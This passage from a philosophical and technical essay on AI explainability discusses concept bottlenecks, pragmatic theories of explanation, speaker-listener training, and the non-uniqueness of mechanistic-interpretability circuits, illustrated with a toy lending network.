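A concept bottleneck model is trained to first predict a list of named concepts, which people have labelled in the training data, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone (Koh and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). A bottleneck model for the lender could use two concepts, "old debt of at least £1,500" and "total debt of at least £3,000". If it refused everyone to whom either applies, it would make the same decisions as the running network for non-negative debts. The running network has a unit for total debt but none for the first concept, so the bottleneck model would explain its own decisions but not how the running network reaches the same ones.

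HINT, from *Taking a HINT* (2019) by Selvaraju and colleagues, also trains the network to match human judgement. People mark the parts of a picture they would look at to answer a question about it, and training penalises the network if its gradients rank the parts in a different order. A heatmap from such a network will tend to match human judgement because the developers trained it to, so the match is weak evidence that the network reasons as people do. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (2020) found that training with random regions improved accuracy about as much as training with the regions people had marked.

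ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2019), learns prototypes during training and ties each one to a patch of a training picture. It classifies a new bird by how closely parts of its picture resemble these patches. The comparison is a real step in the computation, but as with the highlighted shovel, the viewer can't see whether the network used shape or colour. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) showed that JPEG compression artefacts people barely notice can distort the comparison.

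### Leaking through the bottleneck

A bottleneck usually passes on a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept instead of a plain yes or no, and these scores can carry other information that affects the answer. Suppose the lender's bottleneck has only the first concept, "old debt of at least £1,500". Applicants at (1, 1) and (1, 2.5) should both get a "no" for this concept, but the example network accepts the first, with an output of 2, and refuses the second, with 3.5. If training produces scores of 0.1 for the first applicant and 0.3 for the second, both still mean "no", but the final stage can use the difference to make the right decisions. The lender would then tell the second applicant that it refused her because of a slight chance of high old debt, when the real reason was her current debt.

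*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) shows that the scores in trained models carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent this leakage. One check is to round every score to yes or no and see whether accuracy falls, though rounding also discards legitimate information about how sure the network is. Leakage also undermines the main attraction of bottlenecks, that users can correct a concept and get a new answer. An official who changed the second applicant's 0.3 to a firm "no" might reverse the refusal even though her current debt hadn't changed.

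### Explanations that produce the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, demand a closer link between explanation and prediction. They call an explanation aligned if it is part of the model, if the prediction follows from it by a simple operation, and if it applies to features that people can interpret. They doubt that concept-based models qualify, because people have to judge what the learned features mean. Their own networks, called PiNets, calculate one coefficient for each feature z that the user has chosen, and then add up the products:

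output = a + sum over features i of coefficientᵢ(x) × zᵢ

The coefficients change with the input x, so each input has its own linear model. The running example network's outputs fit this form. For non-negative inputs, a is 0 and the coefficients are (2, 0) if x1 is at least as large as x2, and (1, 1) otherwise. These coefficients are also the network's gradients. But Lobet and Chiaromonte regard gradients as by-products of an ordinary network's calculation, whereas a PiNet calculates its output from its coefficients.

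This makes the coefficients real parts of the network, as an ontic explanation requires, but it doesn't make them informative. Another PiNet could first compute the output, 4, and then set the coefficients to (1, 2) so that each input contributes 2. That explanation would also be aligned, but it would only split up an answer the network had already computed. Lobet and Chiaromonte found something similar in an experiment with pictures of simple shapes. One PiNet with a poorly designed second half classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes little better than chance. They suspect that it made its prediction early and passed it through to the output. Better-designed versions located the shapes well, and with additional training techniques they matched carefully tuned Grad-CAM heatmaps.

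Lobet and Chiaromonte go too far when they call every explanation made after the fact a rationalisation. The effect of switching off the running network's second unit is a fact about that network, even though nobody designed the unit to explain anything.

### Does an explanation need a listener?

An explanation built from concepts helps only people who know those concepts. A radiologist can use "consolidation" to understand an X-ray, but most patients can't. Some philosophers conclude that something is an explanation only in relation to an audience, a view that draws on van Fraassen's emphasis on context and Achinstein's emphasis on the act of explaining.

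In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define an AI model as explainable to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give them information from which they can draw the inferences some purpose requires. They argue that comparing how explainable two systems are is well defined only for a given audience and purpose. They describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, where clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. The clinicians had little interest in the cause of the sepsis because the treatment was the same either way.

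Páez also puts understanding first. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that the field lacks a clear goal until it settles what it means to understand a model. He is willing to relax the requirement that explanations be strictly true because he thinks many machine-learning models make it impossible to meet. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), a later version of explanatory pragmatism treats explaining as an interaction whose quality depends on people's goals, tools and contexts as well as on faithfulness. This is milder than the view Morreale and colleagues take from Barad, because faithfulness is still a standard.

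The slogan "no explanation without a listener" understates the role of facts in these accounts. In one of Nyrup and Robinson's examples, Mo's fridge breaks down and he wishes Jill were there, because she understands it. Whether he is right depends on whether Jill can repair the fridge, not on how confident she feels. If explaining is an act, it needs an audience, but the facts it conveys may not. The lender's decision, for example, depended on the applicant's debts before anyone told her so.

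Harding and colleagues turn this division of labour into mathematics. They represent what a listener knows as a set of possible causal situations, each with a probability. An answer of the form "because A" rules out every situation in which A was not a cause. The speaker chooses an answer that will help the listener act well, and the listener takes into account that the speaker chose it for this reason. The goodness of the answer is

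expected reward after hearing the answer − expected reward without it

In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. The right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so if Bob thinks both possibilities are equally likely, his expected reward is 0. Their friend Alice has time to mention only one cause, and tells him, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this tells Bob nothing new. But Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he can work out that it didn't and make the right apology. Her answer therefore has a goodness of 1.

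Harding and colleagues use the same approach to reply to van Fraassen about the fatal car crash. They hold that all four experts cite parts of one causal model, each choosing the part their listeners need. For example, a physician who had seen the crash and was testifying about whether the driver was distracted shouldn't start with the haemorrhage.

However, the goodness formula has no separate penalty for falsehood. If Alice falsely blamed the birthday, her answer would score poorly only because Bob would make the wrong apology. A false answer that led him to the right apology would get a full score. It still wouldn't be an explanation, because the other half of the account requires the cited cause to be real.

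### Training a speaker and a listener

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, base a training procedure on the same theory of conversation. Their "speaker" is a network that receives an image classifier's internal values and produces a short list of claims, such as "black wing: yes" or "brown upperparts: no". Their "listener" is a second network that gets only the claims and has to guess the classifier's prediction. The classifier itself doesn't change. For each picture, the speaker produces four candidate lists, which the software ranks by

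score = fidelity + α × probability the listener gives to the classifier's prediction

Fidelity is the share of claims that are correct, except that a correct "no" counts as 0.4. The four candidates form six pairs, each with a better and a worse list. The speaker learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to train chatbots. The listener then trains on the improved speaker's claims, and the cycle repeats. If α is 0, the listener does not affect the speaker's training.

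The main experiments compared α = 0 with α = 0.2 and measured how often the listener guessed the classifier's prediction:

| Pictures | Possible answers | Claims per list | α = 0 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

The researchers also simulated listeners with different preferences, such as a doctor who prefers clinical terms and a patient who prefers everyday ones. The speaker adapted its choice of claims to each listener, and the listeners' accuracy stayed about the same.

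To test whether people would benefit too, Teneggi and colleagues asked 40 participants to identify birds from the claims alone, choosing among five species. Overall, participants did better with claims from the speakers trained with a listener, especially the one adapted to a preference for colours, patterns and features of the head, but the results varied a lot by species. For the American goldfinch, participants were right 6% of the time with the α = 0 speaker, 52% with the unadapted speaker and 79% with the adapted one, which mentioned the bird's black wings and forehead. For the Wilson's warbler, they did worst with the adapted speaker, at 36% compared with 44% and 60% for the other two, because its claims left out the bill. The researchers had chosen species on which the artificial listeners did well, so the study may overstate how well the method works. Even so, a simulated listener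 is a poor substitute for a person, since the artificial listener recognised every goldfinch from the unadapted speaker's claims, while people were right 52% of the time.

Fidelity in this study means that the claims are true of the picture, which doesn't make them faithful to the network. "Black forehead" may be true of the goldfinch and help people identify it even if the classifier uses only the yellow belly. A speaker that looked up the classifier's answer in a field guide and listed that species' typical features could score very well. Teneggi and colleagues accept that the speaker can mention concepts the classifier doesn't use, and suggest restricting it in future to concepts that statistical tests link to the predictions. They find that the listener is more accurate on classes the classifier gets right more often, but this may be because some birds are easier to recognise and describe.

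A false claim can even raise the score. Six correct "yes" claims that leave the listener at 5% score 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.01. Replacing one of them with a false claim that raises the listener to 95% gives 5/6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 1.02. On the chest X-rays, the speakers trained with a listener made more incorrect claims than those trained without one.

People can also identify a prediction from its explanation more easily than they can use explanations to anticipate a model's behaviour or catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *HIVE* (2022) tested several kinds of visual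 explanation, including ProtoPNet's. Participants tended to trust predictions that came with explanations even when the predictions were wrong, and couldn't reliably tell which were right.

### Satisfying a listener with a false account

If an explanation only has to satisfy its audience, it can be convincing and false. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, want explanations to read as stories because stories are easier to understand. In their example, a model rates an applicant as a good credit risk. A list of SHAP scores becomes a narrative in which the model "starts by looking at" the amount requested, until the applicant's age acts as a counterweight. SHAP scores are averages over every order of the features, so they are not evidence that the model uses any feature first. The story is easier to follow than the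 list partly because it adds a sequence of steps that may be false.

Cedro and Martens show that empty, repetitive text can match or beat real explanations on standard measures of text quality, and they propose seven new measures. One measures how much harder a text becomes to predict when its sentences are shuffled. These measures may detect a good story, but a false story with a clear plot would also score well.

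Kim, who raised the problem of the hypnotic explanation, tries to solve it while still judging explanations by what they do for their audience. He calls an explanation good if it enables people to answer "what if" questions about the model, if it is reasonably accurate about the model's workings, and if people's correct answers aren't due to luck. In his example, an explanation of why a network labelled a bird a cardinal mentions that scarlet tanagers have black wings. Someone who understands it should be able to predict that black wings would make "cardinal" less likely. The rule "add the inputs and then add one" fails this test, since anyone who relied on it would wrongly predict the output at (3, 1) of the network in the running example.

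Kim's test refers to the audience, but the network determines the correct answers to the test's questions. His accuracy requirement doesn't depend on the audience. His account is therefore pragmatic about which explanation to give and realist about what would make it wrong. The European Court similarly requires an explanation to be both intelligible and true to the procedure.

For the applicant at (1, 2.5), lowering either debt would have reversed the refusal, so "because of your old debt" and "because of your current debt" are both true. Citing the current debt is better if she is deciding what to pay off, and citing the old debt is better if she suspects that it is a clerical error. "Because of your postcode" would be false whatever she wanted or believed, since the network doesn't use her postcode.

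Some evaluators already score these qualities separately, although *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation in medical AI. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, assesses an explanation's consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Putting plausibility before fidelity is risky if a failure at one step ends the assessment. Evaluators would then reject a heatmap that correctly shows a network relying on the side markers in chest X-rays, because doctors would find it implausible, and the hospital would not learn of the problem.

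## Circuits and the claim that a network contains its own explanation

A faithful heatmap can reveal that a network relies on the side markers in chest X-rays, but not how the network gets from a marker to a diagnosis. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by looking for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and a simple algorithm that those parts carry out. Some of them believe that the explanation is already inside the network and only needs to be extracted. Others have found that many different explanations of the same behaviour can pass the field's own tests.

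### Circuits, interventions and causal alignment

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as any part of a network that contains at least one path from an input to an output. The paper tests a circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit alone. The circuit's error is the share of inputs for which its output differs from the full network's.

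In the running example, the first unit alone is a perfect circuit for non-negative inputs where x2 is at least as large as x1, because the second unit is off. But at (2, 1) it gives 3, while the full network gives 4. So whether a circuit is good depends on which inputs the researcher wants to explain.

A large network has too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers usually estimate the importance of each part separately by intervening on it. They may ablate a unit, replacing its value with zero or an average, or patch it, copying in the value it had on another input. They keep the parts whose replacement changes the output and then try to work out what each one does.

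Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for its intermediate steps. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the values of some units. Then they run it on another input, the base, but overwrite those units with the recorded values. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The measure of success is called intervention interchange accuracy (IIA):

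IIA = share of base and source pairs for which the altered network and the altered algorithm give the same output

If the IIA is 1 for every step of the algorithm, the network and the algorithm are perfectly aligned.

This test helps settle what the example network does with non-negative inputs. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds the inputs, calculates how much x1 exceeds x2 (or zero if it doesn't), and sums the two results. With (2, 1) as the base and (2, 3) as the source, swapping the source's total into the algorithm gives 5 + 1 = 6. Overwriting the network's first unit with 5 also gives 6. The results also match for any other base and source, and for the second unit.

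The description x1 + max(x1, x2) fails the test because the network's units don't store the larger input, even though the network compares the two. The units have the values 4 and 0 at both (1, 3) and (0, 4), but the maximum is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. If (2, 1) is the base, the algorithm requires an output of 5 after a swap from (1, 3) and 6 after a swap from (0, 4). But an experimenter would copy the same unit values both times, so the outputs can't differ.

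### Attribution graphs

The units of a large language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. To draw an attribution graph, researchers first train a replacement model. It imitates the output of the network's layers using features that are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the graph shows how much each word contributes to each active feature, and how features contribute to later features and to the predicted next word. Researchers delete the weak connections, group similar features and name the groups. They can then check the main connections by intervening on the original network.

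The replacement model can mislead even when its output is right. Suppose someone replaces the running network's two units with the equivalent 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). At (2, 1), a graph of the replacement has no active connection from x2, so it would not show the cancelling in the original network.

If the replacement's output is wrong, researchers can add an error term to make up the difference. At (1, −3) the replacement gives 2 and the network gives 4, so the error term is 2. The graph's numbers would then add up to 4, but half of that output would be unexplained.

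Features are named later, when a person or another AI model looks at the inputs that activate a feature and writes a short description. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a description which predicts when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does in the network. They also cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure. In one misleading case, researchers grouped features as "Michael Jordan", although some responded more strongly to air conditioners. The graph's arrows could still be right if a label were wrong, but someone who read only the labels would get a false explanation.

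### The Explanatory View

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. During training, a network picks up regularities in the data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the resulting internal structure is the reason for its predictions. They reject the view of a network as an oracle that makes predictions without reasons.

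They call the ideal account of this structure the "ur-explanation". An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the values it predicts at each layer should closely match the network's. The formula 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) is faithful to the example network's outputs on non-negative inputs, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because it predicts the wrong values for the units.

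Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the larger system around it, which may include search tools or a procedure for choosing among possible next words.
- **Ontic:** the things it mentions are real. An explanation that says the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk, fails this condition.
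- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives a continuous chain of causes without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but skips the steps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show that it is wrong.

Most of the explanations in earlier sections fail at least one condition. A counterfactual about a loan is falsifiable but doesn't give a chain of causes. Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer also fails, because general laws of expansion don't describe the steps by which heat moves the mercury. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard such explanations as a different kind, not as worthless.

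The ontic condition is the hardest to apply. The network's units are real, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in terms of features, which they compare to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit both. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features, rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that using it means assuming in advance that features are rarely active and combine by addition.

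Those assumptions matter because different sets of features can reproduce the same values exactly. At (2, 1), the units' values are (3, 1). We can write this pair as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), where the features are the total and the excess. We can also write it as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), where the features are x1 and x2. The second description works whenever x1 is at least as large as x2.

A realist about features can still prefer the total and the excess, because the network applies the ReLU to each of them separately. This is true of the computation even if people find another pair of features easier to understand. In a large network, where features may be spread over many units, there may be no simple reason to choose one set over another. Realism about features is therefore more convincing when someone can point to a step that uses the feature than when the feature only makes the values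 easier to describe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network process an input as if it had the property when it does not. The second requirement rules out patterns that carry information people can read but the network does not use.

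The full arithmetic of a network is as faithful as an explanation can be under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because it matches the network's values exactly at every layer. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and say it is usually a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Choosing the best explanation therefore requires something besides faithfulness, and they accept that the choice depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and on how much precision the interpreter needs. So they are realists about what an explanation has to match, but their view of which explanation a person should want is closer to the pragmatic account.

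### Would success be a miracle?

To support their realism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument. The original argument is that if our best scientific theories were far from the truth, it would be a miracle that they predict new phenomena so well. The theories are therefore probably close to the truth, and the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, probably exist.

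Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice. They first treat a trained network as a theory. The network makes accurate predictions about data it was not trained on, which would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. They then treat a researcher's explanation of the network as a theory. If the explanation correctly predicts the values at each layer, and interventions confirm that those values play the right role, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation.

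Van Fraassen, a constructive empiricist, replied to the original argument by noting that science discards theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the survivors succeed. Training similarly discards weights that give wrong answers. But this selection explains success on the training data better than success on new data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise the latter.

The COVID-19 networks are a more serious problem for the first use of the argument. They succeeded on new images from the same sources because of a regularity in the side markers, not in the disease. Success is evidence that a network has learned something real, but we can't tell from success alone what it has learned.

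The argument about researchers' explanations works only if few rival explanations would pass the same tests. If thousands would, it is no miracle that the one a researcher happened to try did too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. Even if success shows that an explanation is roughly true, it doesn't show that no other explanation is.

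### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are identifiable by the field's own criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. They think researchers take uniqueness for granted, and cite papers that describe discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour. That wording is weak evidence of what researchers believe, but whether explanations are unique is a separate question.

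Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a program to try every circuit. For the circuit-first approach, they kept the circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its possible values into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. A complete interpretation had to be consistent from the inputs to the output.

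They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. For the algorithm-first approach, they wrote down two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for places where the intermediate gates might be. They counted only perfect mappings, with an IIA of 1, and only minimal ones, to exclude unnecessary variants. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

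Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks with different starting weights and sizes. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median counts rose steeply:

| Approach | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first: interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first: perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the program skipped circuits that kept most of the network. However, the medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation.

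Larger networks had more explanations, though they might have had fewer if training had left most of each network inactive. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. This fits the idea that spare capacity allows some of the extra explanations, since a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

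Better training helped less. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that aligned with the network. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate had several explanations. An explanation can therefore pass these tests without describing anything the network learned. This is awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, in which ur-explanations consist of learned structure.

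In a more realistic test, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The network had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and an output. They split it at the first three-unit layer and searched only the later part, using the values that the earlier part produced from real images. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each can be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier part. Under their definition, the whole earlier part counts as a circuit, so the full network seems to have at least 3,209 as well.

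The test shows that many circuits can exist when the inputs are real images. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the part of the network that Méloux and colleagues searched was as small as in the XOR experiments. They admit that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

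### What the counts could mean

Someone might conclude from these counts that the network has no mechanism, that one mechanism fits several descriptions, or that current tests can't distinguish rival mechanisms. These conclusions have very different consequences for realism.

Each network in the experiments had a mechanism, a definite series of multiplications and additions, and every interpretation describes some of the resulting values. There may be no single correct translation of that mechanism into logic gates. The networks with no valid explanation had mechanisms that didn't fit the kinds of description the program tried.

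Many of the interpretations look like different descriptions of one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. A certain unit is a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) in 12 of them and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) in the other 12. The interpretations put the boundary between 0 and 1 at different values. Since both boundaries work, the unit must have a high value when neither input is on, a middling value when one is on, and a low value when both are. It distinguishes three cases, and each gate label merges two of them. Both labels are correct but incomplete, and a graded description would be better than either.

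The algorithms that aligned with this network differ even less. The program tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four had perfect minimal mappings, 12 in all. One formula amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "not (both or neither)", which is the same condition. The other two compute XOR and then add the condition that at least one input is on, which is always true when XOR is 1. All 12 mappings use the same unit to detect whether both inputs are on. Méloux and colleagues count the mappings as incompatible because their formulas or locations differ, but someone who found any one of them would know something true and important about the network.

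Sometimes several circuits pass because the network has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the lender's network receives (4, 1). The units have the values 5 and 3, the output is 8, and the lender refuses anyone whose output is 3 or more. Either unit alone would lead to a refusal, so the first unit, the second unit, and both together are each a perfect circuit for this refusal. The mechanism is still clear, since both units contributed and either would have been enough.

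In other cases the tests are too weak. Suppose a researcher tests the running network only on inputs where x2 is 1 and x1 is greater than 1. One hypothesis is that the second unit computes x1 − x2, and another is that it computes x1 − 1. Both predict every value the researcher sees, but at most one can be correct for all inputs. Testing the network at (2, 0), where the unit's value is 2, rules out x1 − 1. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so researchers have few chances to catch such mistakes.

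Méloux and colleagues don't sort their explanations into these groups, so nobody can tell from the totals how many are real rivals. Large totals weaken the argument that a successful explanation must be close to *the* ur-explanation. They are less of a problem for the claim that a successful explanation is approximately true, because the successful explanations may have a lot in common.

### Stricter tests and several purposes

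One response is to set a stricter standard for circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all the network's lower-level states. Researchers who leave a part out must show that it makes no relevant difference. In the lender's example, a researcher could require the circuit to reproduce the output of 8 instead of just the refusal, and then only the circuit with both units would pass.

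Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, since the two one-unit circuits would tie. Méloux and colleagues also ask why we should reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one just because it has one more unit. Requiring a circuit to match every value on every input also has a drawback, because the circuit may then include the whole network, making the explanation no simpler than the network's arithmetic.

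Another response is to accept several explanations and ask what each is for. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over a method that searches for an algorithm's steps among combinations of units. Critics showed that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still let people predict and control the network. Both could be right, because controlling a network and describing how it normally works are different aims.

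Other circuits can matter even for practical purposes, though. An engineer who wants to stop the lender's network from refusing applicants at (4, 1) might delete the first unit after finding that it is a perfect circuit for the refusal. The output would fall to 3, but the network would still refuse them. One circuit may be enough to predict a behaviour, but an engineer who wants to remove it needs to know about all the circuits that can produce it.

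Méloux and colleagues also compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but seem to describe different underlying things. The comparison suggests that we may never be able to choose between rival explanations of a network, and some may be equally good descriptions. But when explanations predict different outcomes, researchers have an unusually good chance of choosing between them because they have complete access to the network.

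### Fixing the level of description

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the counts by asking whether two networks share an interpretation, rather than looking for the one true interpretation of a network. They try to answer this without spelling out the shared interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

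The answer depends on the level of description. The running network and 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), for example, have the same description in terms of outputs but not in terms of units. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation relative to a chosen level, which makes this dependence explicit, just as naming a baseline does for an attribution.

For their test, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside the circuit for the behaviour, which they assume leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as we would expect when both networks have the same interpretation.

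To check this on a task with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count the numbers. They built each algorithm into a network and generated 100 variants of it. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

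They also tested language models on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this task and those in the Pythia family use another. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

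The method doesn't make circuits identifiable. Sun and Toneva used the circuits from the earlier studies to decide which parts of the language models they could safely alter to generate variants. If other circuits would have done as well, someone who started from one of those would have altered different parts and might have got different scores. Fixing the level also doesn't remove the multiplicity that Méloux and colleagues found, because they had already fixed it by allowing only logic gates. But the approach does let researchers ask a question about two networks that can have a definite answer even when each network has many interpretations.

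### Claiming what the evidence identifies

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to make weaker claims where the evidence is weak. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, where evidence for one level doesn't justify claims at the next. The first level, association, is about whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, is about what happens, typically or on average, when someone changes one of them. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

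Suppose researchers want to know why a chatbot refuses harmful requests. If they can predict refusals from the values in some layer, they have found an association, but the model may not use that information there. If changing those values makes the model refuse more often, they know the change has that effect on the prompts they tried. They don't yet know whether other mechanisms also cause refusals, or whether the change would work against a new method of bypassing them.

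By this standard, features from a sparse autoencoder are one way to rewrite a layer's values, and automatic descriptions of those features predict when they are active. A circuit supports the claim that a certain ablation changed the behaviour on certain prompts. None of these results shows that the circuit or the features are unique.

Joshi and colleagues suggest grouping hypotheses into equivalence classes when the available evidence can't separate them. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. A researcher who can't find evidence that separates the remaining hypotheses should report what they have in common. In the XOR network with 12 mappings, for example, the researcher could report that a certain unit detects whether both inputs are on, without choosing a formula.

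They seem too pessimistic about counterfactual claims, which they describe as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone can check what the example network would have output at (2, 1) if its second unit had been 0 by running it again with that one change. Networks are unusual in this respect, since researchers can't rerun a patient or an economy. Checking is harder when the counterfactual involves a human concept, such as what the chatbot would have done if it hadn't recognised a request as harmful. To test that, researchers have to know which internal values amount to recognising harm, and they are still trying to identify them.

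### How much the analyst's choices matter

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) investigated how much non-uniqueness affects people who use ordinary tools on a language model, which the XOR experiments could not show. It used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, a standard test case for circuits. The concern was practical, because if a company files a circuit as part of its technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, a second analyst with the same tools should reach a compatible conclusion.

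Mahale varied seven choices, using only options that researchers had already published:

- how to score the importance of each connection;
- how to disable the connections outside the circuit;
- where to get the altered inputs that some of these procedures need;
- how to measure the circuit's performance;
- how strict a threshold to apply;
- which form of the prompt to use;
- which random sample of prompts to use.

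One scoring method crashed every time. The others left 15,840 combinations, but for 52.3% of them no circuit met the threshold. A program translated each of the 7,561 remaining results into a statement about where in the model the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the circuit is widely distributed and mainly in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The next most common, that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%.

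Agreeing on one choice in advance made a limited difference:

| What analysts hold fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Circuit size had the largest effect, though it was a result of the seven choices and not one of them. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and about 60% of the results came from those two extremes. Mahale holds that the two most common statements contradict each other, but both could be true, because a sparse circuit in the late layers could be part of a much larger circuit whose connections are mostly in the early layers. The statements conflict if each analyst claims to have found the whole mechanism.

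Size also affects the measured overlap between circuits. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either one. But if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely within one of 10,000, the overlap on this measure is 0.1%. A low figure can therefore mean that the analysts found different parts of the network, or that one found a small part of what the other found.

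Comparing circuits of the same size is more informative, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed even when the statement mentioned only the layers. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often (38.2%), so the tools were detecting something about the model. But two careful analysts could still give a regulator different accounts of where a behaviour comes from.

Mahale tested whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their differences by comparing which examples they got right. Given their overall accuracy, they agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits aren't just different versions of one mechanism. A simpler explanation for the smallest circuits is that they were right on only about 51% of the examples, roughly what someone would get by guessing between the two names. They don't reproduce the behaviour, so we can learn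 little from their disagreement about how the model does it. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. They differed much less, because they made few mistakes, though those mistakes fell on different examples.

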